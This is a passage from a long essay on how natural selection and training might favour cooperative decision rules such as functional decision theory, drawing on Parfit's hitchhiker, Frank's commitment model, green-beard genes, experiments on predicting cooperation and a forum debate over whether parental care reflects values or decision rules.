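This comparison needs a different Predictor from the one in Topper's simulation. There, the contents of box B depend only on what an agent would do on seeing two full boxes, so refusing the $1,000 after finding box B empty achieves nothing, and functional agents take it. Spite helps only if the Predictor puts the million in box B for people it expects would take only that box even if they found it empty.

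A thief can be a Predictor of this kind. Suppose his victim loses food worth 10 offspring, and would lose another 5 offspring by taking revenge. If he can tell who is vengeful, he might rob 10 per cent of vengeful neighbours and 60 per cent of forgiving ones. Vengeful neighbours then lose an average of 0.1 × 15, or 1.5, and forgiving ones lose 0.6 × 10, or 6. If he instead robs 60 per cent of each group, vengeful neighbours lose an average of 9 and do worse than forgiving ones.

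The commenter acknowledged that revenge can also have an ordinary causal purpose, because it discourages people from causing trouble again, but said that most people seemed more vengeful than causal decision theory would recommend. This is only an impression, and it would be hard to test. Until recently, most people lived among neighbours who would hear about any act of revenge, so a strong urge for revenge might have evolved through its effects on reputation and persisted where reputation no longer matters.

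### Shared genes and shared reasoning

Another commenter thought the argument for functional decision theory was roughly right, but raised a difficulty. Suppose two organisms work in exactly the same way but have completely different genes. A functional decision theorist would treat their decisions as one, whereas evolution would presumably favour doing so only for organisms with the same genes.

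Relatedness links the help an organism gives to the help it receives, but shared reasoning does so only while both sides keep reasoning the same way. Suppose two unrelated lineages have independently evolved the same rule of helping anyone who reasons as they do, and a mutant in one lineage stops helping. The mutation doesn't change the other lineage's genes, so its members go on helping the mutant until they notice the difference, and the mutant receives help without giving any. If the mutant lived among close relatives, many of them would soon carry the mutation too, and the help it received would decline.

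The first commenter then suggested that updateless decision theory was a better description. In that case, selection would favour organisms that act on the policy they would have wanted to commit to at birth, or at their last mutation. The commenter was not sure about this either, and noted that sharing genes and sharing a program are both matters of degree.

A policy adopted at birth can affect how every later driver judges a traveller, so it makes sense for the policy to include paying the driver. But it comes too late to affect Prometheus, who judged the embryo, or the traveller's ancestors. An organism that commits at birth could therefore pay its rescuers without owing anything to natural selection. This policy is narrower than a fully updateless one.

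Similarity comes in degrees, so we also need to know how much is enough. A participant in *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* imagined a universe that keeps producing mutated clones, which play the prisoner's dilemma against their imperfect copies. They asked how strong a correlation the most successful decision theory would assume between the two players' policies.

Topper's payoffs allow a partial answer. A player who cooperates loses 3 points and gives the other player 6, whatever the other does. If copies make the same choice 80 per cent of the time, cooperating earns 5.8 points on average and defecting 5.2. At 75 per cent the two are equal, and below that defecting is better. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold, since a 75 per cent match means an *r* of one half.

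As Skyrms showed for fitness in general, selection depends on how often bearers of each trait actually meet cooperators. Agents would do best if the correlation they assumed matched the real one. They would have to revise that assumption as mutations accumulated, which no decision theory does automatically. Topper describes this as the main open problem for functional decision theory, because there is no known method for finding such dependencies in data.

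### Training in place of selection

In the argument from time, the author proposed that a theory of rational agency should rest on an idealised notion of what natural selection favours. After forum readers pointed out that a sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence might face no selection at all, the author asked whether the method used to train it could play the same role.

Bell and colleagues studied a related question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. Bell and colleagues considered programs that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that such a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts still look best given that the program follows it. In some environments similar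 to Newcomb's problem, this prevents the program from settling on any of the best policies.

Suppose the Predictor knows how likely the program is to take one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If the program takes one box 90 per cent of the time, the Predictor fills box B 90 per cent of the time. The program's records then show an average of $900,000 for taking one box and $901,000 for taking both, so it takes both more often. The Predictor then fills box B less often, but the average for taking both remains $1,000 higher. The program ends up with little more than $1,000 a round, although nobody gave it a causal theory of choice.

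If the Predictor instead foresees each individual act with 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing has by far the better record, so the program learns to take one box. Caspar Oesterheld's essay *Doing What Has Worked Well in the Past Leads to Evidential Decision Theory* takes its title from this kind of result.

A training method can also work more like Topper's simulation, by scoring whole programs and copying the best. This would favour one-boxers with either Predictor, because a program that always takes one box earns far more than one that always takes both. Training can therefore stand in for natural selection in this respect only if it compares complete policies, as reproduction does, rather than the recorded rewards of separate acts.

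## Can cooperators be recognised, and can the test be faked?

In Topper's simulated prisoner's dilemma, agents could cooperate safely because the programmer gave them a signal of their opponent's type that was 90 per cent accurate. People who meet strangers have to get such a signal from a face, a voice or a promise. If they can, human judges could make the predictions that Barta assigns to Omega, and natural selection would only have to shape the people on both sides of the bargain.

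### A driver who reads body language

In a comment on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Perplexed disliked examples with omniscient beings and doubted that natural selection had prepared anyone for meeting them. In Perplexed's version of the hitchhiker, the traveller promises to pay, and the driver judges from his body language that he is probably not lying and takes him to the city. The traveller then pays because breaking his promise would bother him more than losing the money.

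Suppose the lift costs $1,000 and breaking a promise would feel as bad to the traveller as losing $1,500. After the rescue, paying is still better for him by the equivalent of $500, so he pays even though he considers only the effects of his act. A driver who can tell how the traveller feels about promises can predict that he will pay.

This account works only if travellers dislike breaking promises and are bad at lying, and drivers are good at noticing lies. Perplexed supposed that selection had adjusted all these traits to suit dealings between ordinary people.

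Barta answered that a Parfitian filter also produced our difficulty in lying. Someone about to lie would like to be good at it, just as the traveller in the city would like to keep his money, but other people have treated the would-be liar better because he lies badly. This fits Barta's more modest claim that neighbours, rather than selection, are the Predictors.

### Frank's model of conscience

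The economist Robert Frank had already proposed a model of this kind in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). He starts with blushing. A blush can embarrass someone by exposing a lie, but being known as a blusher helps when other people are deciding whom to trust. In Frank's model, tastes spread when they help people bind themselves to acts they will later find unattractive.

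Frank's book *Passions within Reason* (1988) extends the idea to emotions such as guilt, love and anger. An article in Prospect gives the example of a female animal that abandons a wounded mate because she would do better with a healthy one. Affection usually stops humans from doing this, and the article argues that people benefit in the long run because couples stay together in bad times. If a potential partner can see such affection, it works like a guarantee that the person will stay, even without kinship or repeated dealings.

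The book gives a numerical example in which two people enter a joint venture. The table shows the payoff to the person choosing the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 2 |

If nobody can tell cooperators from defectors, people pair at random. Defectors then earn 2 more than cooperators on average, whatever the mix, and cooperators die out. If everyone can tell them apart at no cost, cooperators choose each other and earn 4. Defectors are left with one another, earn 2, and die out.

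Now suppose that scrutiny lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1 and always finds another cooperator. A cooperator who scrutinises potential partners gets 4 − 1 = 3. One who takes the first partner available gets 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. Scrutiny therefore gives the higher payoff when 4*h* is less than 3, that is, when cooperators make up less than three quarters of the population. Frank uses the same figures in the book and also arrives at 75 per cent.

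Below this share, cooperators check their partners and earn 3 while defectors earn 2, so cooperators become more common. Above it, cooperators stop checking. At 80 per cent, for example, they earn 3.2, while defectors earn (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 2), or 5.2, and become more common. Neither type can eliminate the other, because defectors do better only when cooperators are common enough to stop checking.

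The share of cooperators may rise and fall around three quarters without settling there. If people leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs and a generation starts with 70 per cent cooperators, the next three generations have about 78, 68 and 76 per cent.

The mixture depends on how much scrutiny subtracts from a cooperator's payoff. If it subtracts *k*, scrutiny stops being worthwhile when cooperators reach a share of 1 − *k*/4, which is 90 per cent if *k* is 0.4 and 60 per cent if *k* is 1.6. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching summary of the model, also concludes that the proportion of defectors is higher when detection subtracts more. With these payoffs, the share of cooperators falls gradually only until *k* reaches 2. Above that, a cooperator who scrutinises others earns less than the 2 that defectors earn from each other, and cooperators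 disappear.

Defectors persist in this example even though scrutiny never fails. Frank's article also allows for imperfect signals, which let some defectors look as honest as some cooperators. This gives defectors another way to survive and raises the question of why they do not all look honest.

### A convincing face

A traveller who looks honest but then refuses to pay gets the lift and keeps the $1,000. He does better than an honest traveller, so it seems that selection should favour people who fool the driver over people who pay him.

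Suppose that in the joint venture, Frank's cooperators work only with people who have an honest face, which anyone can see without effort. Defectors with the same face then evolve. If a share *g* of the people with honest faces are real cooperators, a cooperator earns 4*g* on average and a mimic earns 6*g* + 2(1 − *g*), or 2 + 4*g*, which is always 2 more. Mimics spread until an honest face no longer helps anyone identify a cooperator, and cooperators then die out as they would if people paired at random.

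Cooperators can survive if faking the face lowers a defector's payoff by more than 2. This can hold even if a cooperator loses nothing by showing the face, because what matters is how much someone else would lose by faking it. Frank gives the example of a toad's croak. A deep croak takes a large toad no great effort, but it is good evidence of size because a small toad can't easily croak as deeply. For human faces, Frank relies on research by Paul Ekman, the driver in Yudkowsky's version of the hitchhiker. Ekman found that most people cannot deliberately move some of the facial muscles that move when they feel an emotion.

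This makes faking harder, but it doesn't explain why people haven't become better at it. A defector could also avoid having to fake by sincerely intending to pay when he promises and changing his mind in the city. His face would reveal nothing, because he would not yet have decided to cheat.

Binmore (2006) is sceptical for reasons of this kind. He sees Frank's claim as part of an argument that goes back at least to 1726, when Joseph Butler tried to rebut Thomas Hobbes's view that rational self-interest largely explains human cooperation. Binmore sides with Hobbes and reports a "weary sense of déjà vu" whenever somebody suggests that people reliably reveal their dispositions through involuntary expressions. Before Frank, David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is rational to become disposed to cooperate with other cooperators, provided people are at least translucent,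 meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing. Binmore's objection applies to both arguments, since neither works if people are opaque.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between the ability to read other people's intentions and the ability to mislead them. The two abilities may stay level, each improving to keep up with the other, or one may get ahead. We therefore can't infer from an arms race alone whether a driver today can spot a liar.

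Mimics also do better when they are rare. Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp but no sting, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave them alone too. If hoverflies greatly outnumbered wasps, most of the striped insects a bird tried would be good to eat, and the stripes would stop protecting either insect. Similarly, a swindler prospers in a town where people trust an honest face, but each additional swindler gives people more reason not to trust one. An imperfect signal can therefore last a long time without becoming reliable.

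### Green beards and secret handshakes

Biologists have a similar problem with genes whose bearers might recognise one another. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearers a visible mark and makes them notice the mark on others and help whoever has it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the mark, and biologists now call these green-beard genes. The helper and the recipient need not be relatives, because the beard shows that they share the gene for helping.

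The green beard can be faked, because one mutation can produce an animal that has the beard but helps nobody. This animal receives the same help as the others but gives up nothing to help them, so its descendants spread among the helpers, as the mimics do among Frank's cooperators.

Some green beards are harder to fake because the mark and the behaviour are the same thing. When cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* starve, they gather into a stalk that holds up a ball of spores. The gene *csA* gives a cell a surface protein that sticks to the same protein on other cells. *Single-Gene Greenbeard Effects in the Social Amoeba* (Queller et al., 2003) found that on soil, cells with the working gene pulled one another into the gathering and left behind many cells that lacked it. A cell cannot display this protein without also being sticky. It might still cheat later by avoiding the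 stalk, because stalk cells die and only the spores reproduce.

The economist Arthur Robson described a version for strategies in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990), which calls the signal a secret handshake. Suppose everyone defects in the joint venture and earns 2. A few mutants start to make a new signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it, and defect against everyone else. When two mutants meet, they earn 4 each, and otherwise they earn 2 like the rest of the population. If mutants make up a tenth of the population, they average 2.2, so they spread.

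Then a second kind of mutant appears that makes the signal but always defects. While this mutant is very rare, it earns 6 from a tenth of the population and 2 from everyone else, an average of 2.4. It spreads faster than the original mutants and eventually replaces them. Once everyone makes the signal and defects, everyone earns 2 again, and a new signal could restart the process. The handshake can therefore start cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma but cannot sustain it.

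The result is different if cheating brings no gain. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hares gets 2. In a population of hare hunters, mutants can use a secret handshake to find each other and hunt stags. A cheat who gives the handshake and then hunts hares gets 2 instead of 4, so cheats don't spread. Parfit's hitchhiker is like the prisoner's dilemma rather than the stag hunt, because the traveller gains by cheating after the driver has trusted him.

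### Nobody to fool in the nest

Barta's argument assumes that minds cannot get through the filter just by appearing likely to pay. Parental care seems to satisfy this assumption. A hen gains nothing by looking like an attentive mother, because her chicks starve if she doesn't feed them. The number of chicks that grow up depends on what she does, not on anyone's judgement of her, so the filter will go on favouring care even if hens become very good at deception.

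This supports Barta's claim that parental care can survive by being selected, but I think it weakens the analogy with Omega. A liar can exploit Parfit's driver because the driver has to act before he knows whether the traveller will pay. A perfect Omega can't be fooled because its predictions are always correct, whereas selection can't be fooled because it makes no predictions. Feeding the chicks, which corresponds to paying the driver, causes them to survive, and selection acts on that result. A neglectful daughter of an attentive mother does receive care that she won't give her own chicks, but she doesn't have to deceive anyone to get it.

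Some birds do leave descendants without feeding them. A cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of another species, such as a reed warbler, which raises the chick. Cuckoo eggs often resemble the host's eggs. Warblers that throw out odd-looking eggs waste less effort on other birds' young, and this gives better-matching cuckoo eggs an advantage. But here the cuckoo is fooling a warbler that can judge eggs by their appearance, so the case fits Perplexed's account, in which other animals do the judging and selection shapes both sides.

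### How visible do preferences have to be?

Frank's cooperators need other people to see something of their character. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied how much this visibility matters. Their model resembles Alger and Weibull's, except that people pair at random and see each other's preferences always, never, or with some probability in between.

If people always see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other behaviour would give everyone a higher payoff if they all adopted it. This rules out mutual defection in Frank's joint venture, because mutants could recognise each other by their preferences, earn 4 each by cooperating, and defect against everyone else. This works like the secret handshake, except that cheats cannot copy the signal, because the signal is the preference itself and everyone can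 see theirs too.

If nobody can see anybody's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and the joint venture has only one, in which both defect. (This assumes random pairing, since assortment through kinship can support cooperation among people who can't see each other's preferences.)

Results are less predictable when people can see each other's preferences only some of the time. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are hidden can become unstable if people have even a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences. Suppose both partners see each other's preferences in one meeting out of a hundred, and some mutants cooperate only when they see that their partner is also a mutant. With each other, the mutants earn 4 in that one meeting and 2 in the other 99, an average of 2.02. With ordinary defectors they earn 2, the same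 as everybody else, so their meetings with each other give them a slightly higher average than the defectors.

Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that this depends on how informative the signal of a partner's preferences is, as well as how often people receive it. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often people receive it. (An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by changing behaviour alone, as in mutual defection.) Suppose that mutants give off a certain look 51 per cent of the time and ordinary defectors 49 per cent. A rare mutant who cooperates whenever she sees this look will mostly be cooperating with defectors. She does so in about 49 per cent of her meetings and loses 2 each time, an average loss of about 0.98 per meeting.

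Reading someone's face after a short conversation seems more like receiving Pardo's vague signal than like getting an occasional perfect view, although the face may be much more informative than his result assumes. The models also don't explain why anyone's preferences should be visible. Larry Samuelson, introducing a group of papers on the subject in 2001, argued that a satisfactory model would have to explain this instead of assuming it. Cooperators would benefit from being easy to read and defectors from being hard to read, so selection can change how visible preferences are.

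### Predicting strangers in the laboratory

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, tested whether people who have just met can predict each other's choices. Students who didn't know each other talked for 30 minutes in groups of three, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Afterwards, each student chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. Two cooperators received $2 each, and two defectors $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. A player who intended to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative.

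The 99 students made 198 predictions, of which 151 (76 per cent) were correct. They were right in 130 of the 161 cases where they predicted cooperation, and in 21 of the 37 where they predicted defection. But people cooperated in 146 of the 198 cases, so someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right 74 per cent of the time.

The students still did better than chance, since they would have been right about 65 per cent of the time if they had made the same number of each prediction at random. They evidently learned something from their conversations, because they expected cooperation from 89 per cent of the people who cooperated, but they also expected it from 60 per cent of those who defected.

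Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications, by Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). In all six, students knew about the game while they talked. Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a player predicting cooperation for a cooperator divided by the odds of predicting it for a defector. A ratio of 1 means predictions are unrelated to choices. Frank, Gilovich and Regan's raw counts give a ratio of about 5.5.

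The table gives results for the new studies and the reanalysis of Brosig's data, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in the last column.

| Study | Players | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
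| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | groups of 3, 30 minutes | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | groups of 2 or 3, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |

Study 1 failed to reproduce the original finding. Sparks and colleagues wondered whether small differences in method explained the failure, so they designed study 2 as a closer copy of the original. Study 1 had the largest groups, which may have made the conversations less revealing, but this explanation came after the fact. In study 3, players learned one another's decisions afterwards, which gave them an ordinary reason to protect their reputations.

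Combining all six studies gives an odds ratio of 2.19 (interval 1.34 to 3.57), or 1.99 without study 3. The effect is small, and the studies vary more than chance would easily explain. The analysis leaves out players who openly promised to defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would have raised the apparent accuracy even though predicting an announced defection takes no skill.

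Acquaintance between players does not seem to explain the overall result. In study 1, 11.9 per cent of the games were between acquaintances, and Sparks and colleagues expected a similar minority in their other two studies. The acquaintances in study 1 predicted correctly 70 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have given 74.5 per cent. Brosig's few acquainted players predicted each other perfectly, but removing them lowered the odds ratio only from 2.58 to 2.34.

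Sparks and colleagues note that people tend to predict cooperation less accurately when the players don't know that a game is coming, or when the judges see only pictures or video. One study they cite is Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), *Defectors Cannot Be Detected During "Small Talk" with Strangers*. A review by Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys (2017), *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?*, found that people had small but real accuracy after conversations or video clips and more difficulty with still pictures. This suggests that any useful information comes more from how people behave than from the shape of their faces.

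These experiments don't establish Frank's whole theory, which requires lasting differences in character. A player may instead have predicted a decision her partner made during the conversation. Two people who get on well may both decide to cooperate, and each could then guess the other's choice from her own. The players also had reasons to be careful. They attended the same university, and Sparks and colleagues doubt that people who have just talked face to face fully believe a game will have no later consequences.

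Even the accuracy in the original study would not have made cooperators richer than defectors in Frank, Gilovich and Regan's game, where cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the partner $2. If partners had cooperated exactly when they predicted cooperation, they would have cooperated with cooperators 89 per cent of the time and with defectors 60 per cent of the time. Cooperators would then have received about 59 cents more from their partners than defectors did, which is less than the dollar they gave up. They might have done better if they could have refused to play with people they distrusted, as Frank's cooperators can, but the players in these studies had no such choice.

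A driver in the desert can refuse, and the traveller has much more at stake. Suppose a driver with the combined odds ratio of 2.19 trusts 80 per cent of honest travellers. He then also trusts about 65 per cent of dishonest ones, who get home without paying. If the traveller's life is worth $1,000,000, being honest pays as long as the lift costs less than about $192,000. So honesty can pay in Parfit's hitchhiker even when the driver is a mediocre judge of character.

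## Do selected cooperators follow a different decision theory, or do they simply care?

A driver who can tell which travellers will pay does not need to know why. A traveller may pay because he cares about the driver, or because he follows a decision rule under which paying is best even for a selfish person. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Barta offers both kinds of explanation for three cases.

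| | Explanation by values | Explanation by decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller pays Omega | He wants Omega to have the cent more than he wants to keep it | He values only his own benefit, but only rules that lead to payment get through the filter |
| Parents care for their children | They value their children's welfare as well as their own | They value only their own welfare, but only rules that can survive natural selection remain |
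| A prisoner refuses to testify against his accomplice | It would hurt him to see the accomplice in jail | He values only his own welfare, but his rule survived earlier filters |

In each case, Barta prefers the decision-rule explanation. He doesn't deny that parents love their children or that love moves them to act. But he claims that a self-interested person with a good decision rule would do the same things, and that what we experience as love or conscience may be how it feels to follow such a rule.

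Perplexed saw no need for a different decision theory. Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. Perplexed held that parents obviously include their children's welfare in theirs, and that the prisoner's includes a large penalty for betraying his accomplice. Suppose testifying shortens his sentence by a year whatever his accomplice does, but he would hate betraying a friend as much as two more years in prison. He is then better off staying silent, even if he considers only the effects of his act.

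### Counting assumptions

Barta argues that a decision rule explains payment more simply than values do. An explanation by values has to add a terminal value, meaning something the traveller wants for its own sake, such as Omega's enrichment. Barta's explanation adds only that the traveller's rule can survive the filter. He thinks this is not an extra assumption, because anyone who has been rescued must have such a rule, whatever that person values.

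The filter guarantees that survivors pay, but it doesn't determine why they pay. Barta accepts that a grateful traveller with an ordinary decision rule gets through. To explain payment without gratitude, he has to assume that people have a rule that gives weight to acausal links, which the filter doesn't imply. His explanation therefore assumes an unusual rule instead of an extra value, and it isn't clear which is the larger assumption.

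Barta has a better argument when he considers many cases together. If we explain each unrewarded act by a new terminal value, we soon have separate values for honour, gratitude and loyalty to accomplices. With a silent Omega, he says, we might even have to suppose that the traveller values keeping a promise that nobody received. A single rule that covered all these acts would be a simpler explanation.

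But the rule would have to say how much weight to give acausal links. Perplexed asked about this, and whether we would need to know our evolutionary history to work it out. Barta replied that the exact weights were beyond the scope of his article. Without them, the theory doesn't predict whether a parent would give up only a meal for her child or her life.

Perplexed replied with two principles, but didn't mean either to be very convincing. One was Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more than we need, which Perplexed took to count against acausal links. The other, which Perplexed called "Perplexed's tweezers", was not to put much trust in explanations one doesn't understand.

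Another commenter, borrowing from Nozick, suggested that the traveller may treat paying as a side constraint, a limit on what he will do that he does not weigh against his goals. The commenter thought this described most refusals to break promises better than talk of goals does. Perplexed disliked having both utilities and constraints in one theory, and had rarely met anyone who wouldn't break a promise if the stakes were high enough. A man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch will usually break the promise to take an injured child to hospital, which suggests that keeping it has a large but finite value for him.

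### Two mothers who make the same choices

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Perplexed thought this method could in principle measure a parent's concern for her children, whereas a selfish utility function hidden behind an unusual decision rule would be hard to measure even in principle. Barta answered that choices do not determine a unique utility function.

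A small example shows what he meant. Suppose Ruth and Clara can each give up some food so that her child gets more.

- Ruth values her child's food half as much as her own, and considers only the effects of her choice.
- Clara values only her own food, but gives weight to acausal links. She thinks her own mother was 50 percentage points more likely to have made the same sacrifice for her if she makes it now than if she doesn't. She counts this benefit even though she ate the food long ago.

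If whoever makes the sacrifice loses *c* and the child gains *b*, Ruth and Clara both value the sacrifice at *b*/2 − *c*. Ruth counts the *b*/2 for the child's gain, while Clara counts it for the food she would be more likely to have received.

| Mother gives up | Child gains | Ruth's score | Clara's score | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | help |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | refuse |
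| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | help |

Watching a thousand such choices would show only that each mother helps when her child gains more than twice what she loses. The one half measures affection if we assume that both mothers consider only the effects of their choices, or the strength of a supposed link if we assume that both are selfish. So Barta is right that the choices don't settle the question, and Perplexed is right that we can measure a parent's concern once we have chosen a decision rule.

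Beliefs add to the problem. In Barta's example, a person reaches for an apple rather than an orange. She may prefer apples, or she may like both equally but think she is more likely to get the apple. Similarly, a third mother might value her child's food as much as her own but expect a neighbour to steal half of the child's food. She would make the same choices as Ruth and Clara.

A parent could also be selfish, follow an ordinary decision rule, and enjoy looking after children. Commenters disagreed about whether parents do enjoy it. One cited a magazine article against the idea that parenthood is a joy, and another suggested that parents may be no happier from moment to moment but more satisfied when they look back. A parent said that the best moment of most days involved their child. A strong urge to care for children wouldn't show that parents enjoy it, because people can want things they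 don't enjoy. According to one commenter, rats that kept pressing a button to stimulate their own brains felt anticipation rather than pleasure.

Perplexed and Barta never resolved their dispute about revealed preference, and Perplexed eventually suspected that both of them were wrong. But Perplexed had also suggested a useful test, which was to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes. If a traveller gives the driver $1,000 after promising to pay and $50 when he has promised nothing, most of the $1,000 is due to the promise and not to his liking for the driver. The same method that separates these two motives might also separate values from decision rules.

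### Cases that might separate them

Robin, who had divided the hitchhiker's story into steps, looked for cases in which the two explanations imply different acts. One involves "Nomega", a predictor who wasn't in the desert and never gave the traveller a lift. A traveller who values making predictors richer should pay Nomega too, whereas one who responds to an acausal link should pay only Omega. Robin assumed that hitchhikers would not pay Nomega. This counts against a general fondness for predictors, but hardly anyone would explain payment that way. Explanations that appeal to gratitude or honour are more plausible, and the case doesn't count against them, because those values also lead people to pay only those who helped them.

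Robin's other case is a parent who makes sacrifices for her children although her own parents made none for her. Robin thought this would favour the values explanation, since her care has no earlier care to be linked to. Barta agreed about the first caring parent in a species, but still preferred the decision-rule explanation for that parent's descendants. They exist because their ancestors cared, so he thought they act just as they would if they recognised the link.

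The concession seems to weaken Barta's position more than he allowed. He says the descendants care from the same psychological impulse as the first carer. If she had that impulse without any link, then theirs is not a response to a link either. Barta can still say that caring parents behave as though they had recognised a link. But this describes the result of the impulse, and someone who explains care by love can accept it.

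Adoption raises a similar difficulty. An adoptive mother's existence did not usually depend on anyone's willingness to raise an unrelated child, so a selfish woman who considered acausal links would have little reason to adopt. Someone who values children, or becomes attached to any child she lives with, may have plenty of reason. Barta could reply that a rule shaped by ordinary parenthood also operates when the child is adopted. That is possible, but a rule that operates with or without a link is hard to distinguish from affection. People who were adopted don't provide a clean test, because they might adopt out of sympathy or because they see a link with their own parents' choice.

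Barta mentioned that many people report not wanting children but then want to care for the ones they have. Robin thought this favoured the decision-rule explanation, because if concern for children were a terminal value, we would not expect to find adults of breeding age who want none. This persuaded Robin about parenthood, but Robin was "still thinking" about the wider theory.

The inference doesn't hold, because valuing the welfare of one's children is different from wanting to have children. People can care about their friends without wanting more of them. Suppose a woman values a life without children at 100, having a child she looks after at 60, and having a child she neglects at 20. She avoids having children, but if she has one, she looks after it. She needs only an ordinary utility function and decision rule to behave this way.

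If anything, her reluctance is a slight problem for Barta. She owes her existence to her parents' decision to have a child as well as to their care. A rule that counted both would give her a reason to have children, not just to look after them.

Robin had also asked why a system for recognising acausal links should start working when a child is born, since the situation looks nothing like the hitchhiker's. Barta replied that his opponents had to explain why a parent's values would change at that moment. Perplexed answered that they need not change. A mother may always have been disposed to care for any child she had, and the birth gives her one. She may also discover what she wants, as people do when they first taste garlic ice cream or first see their baby smile.

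### Taste buds and begging chicks

Both explanations suppose that the parent weighs outcomes and chooses among them, but much of the behaviour that selection has produced may not work this way. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology. They argue that organisms carry out their adaptations, which are traits that spread because they helped earlier bearers to reproduce, and do not pursue reproduction as such.

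Yudkowsky uses taste buds as an example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them got more of the calories they needed. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but people still like ice cream. As the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out, if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

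In a longer version of the remark, which the wiki quotes, Tooby and Cosmides explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and fit its behaviour to what the situation requires. LessWrong's *adaptation executors* describes evolution as a statistical fact about which ancestors reproduced. For a similar reason, a commenter on Barta's post rejected his description of parents as limited to certain decision theories. The commenter pointed out that evolution is not guiding parents now and affects them only through their genes.

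A mother bird's care may consist of a few responses, such as putting food into any open beak in her nest. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick this way, although the chick is unrelated to her. She can do this without valuing the chick or seeing any link between her own care and the care her mother gave her.

Perplexed's parable of the red flowers takes this further. A bee has just brought pollen to a red flower, so the flower already has what it needs, and giving the bee nectar is a small loss. But the other flowers in the field are its siblings. If their genes lead them all to withhold nectar, the bee moves to the white flowers in the next field, and no red flowers grow the following year. Perplexed offered the story as an improvement on Omega because the bee isn't omniscient. The flower's situation also has the form of a Parfit-style problem, yet nobody would ask whether the flower cares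 about the bee or follows updateless decision theory.

Human parents are more flexible than flowers. One commenter who liked Barta's post thought that our minds have reflex-like responses as well as parts that model the world and work out consequences, and that decision theory describes even the modelling parts imperfectly. Another thought that people act to keep certain feelings and perceptions within tolerable limits, rather than to maximise anything. On this view, a father might get up because he can't bear the baby's crying any longer. Perplexed asked what such a person would do if several acts, or none, kept everything within the limits, and wanted the idea to be scrutinised as closely as economists had scrutinised maximisation.

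Perplexed's own position is open to a similar challenge. Perplexed defined utility as whatever a person maximises when making decisions, and a critic replied that defining a thing does not show that it exists. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximising a utility function, but they did not prove that people's preferences satisfy those conditions. Barta has the same problem, because the selfish parents he describes also have utility functions.

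*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a passage about drives, which fall between reflexes and calculations. Early animals had fixed responses, such as growing towards light. Later ones had drives, such as hunger, and found their own ways to satisfy them. A hungry person can work out how to get a slice of cheese from a refrigerator, even though no ancestor evolved that response.

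Human parental care looks more like hunger than like a plant's growth towards light. A mother who reads about her son's illness on the internet is doing something no distant ancestor could have done, and she would try something else if the connection failed. This is good evidence that she has his recovery as a goal, although she need not have reproduction as one. It doesn't prove that his recovery is a terminal goal, since Clara might make the same search.

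Both descriptions can also fit the same system. A chess computer executes instructions that make it search for strong positions. Similarly, a parent may execute an adaptation that consists of valuing her children. So the point about adaptations does not refute the explanation by values, but we can't assume that explanation just because care is useful.

### When wants and rules evolve together

One commenter on Barta's post suggested that selection began with selfish creatures that followed causal decision theory. The commenter thought selection could have given them a better decision rule, but a quick change to what they wanted was easier, and this change became part of our morality. This is plausible, but the commenter gave no evidence that mutations change wants more easily than decision rules.

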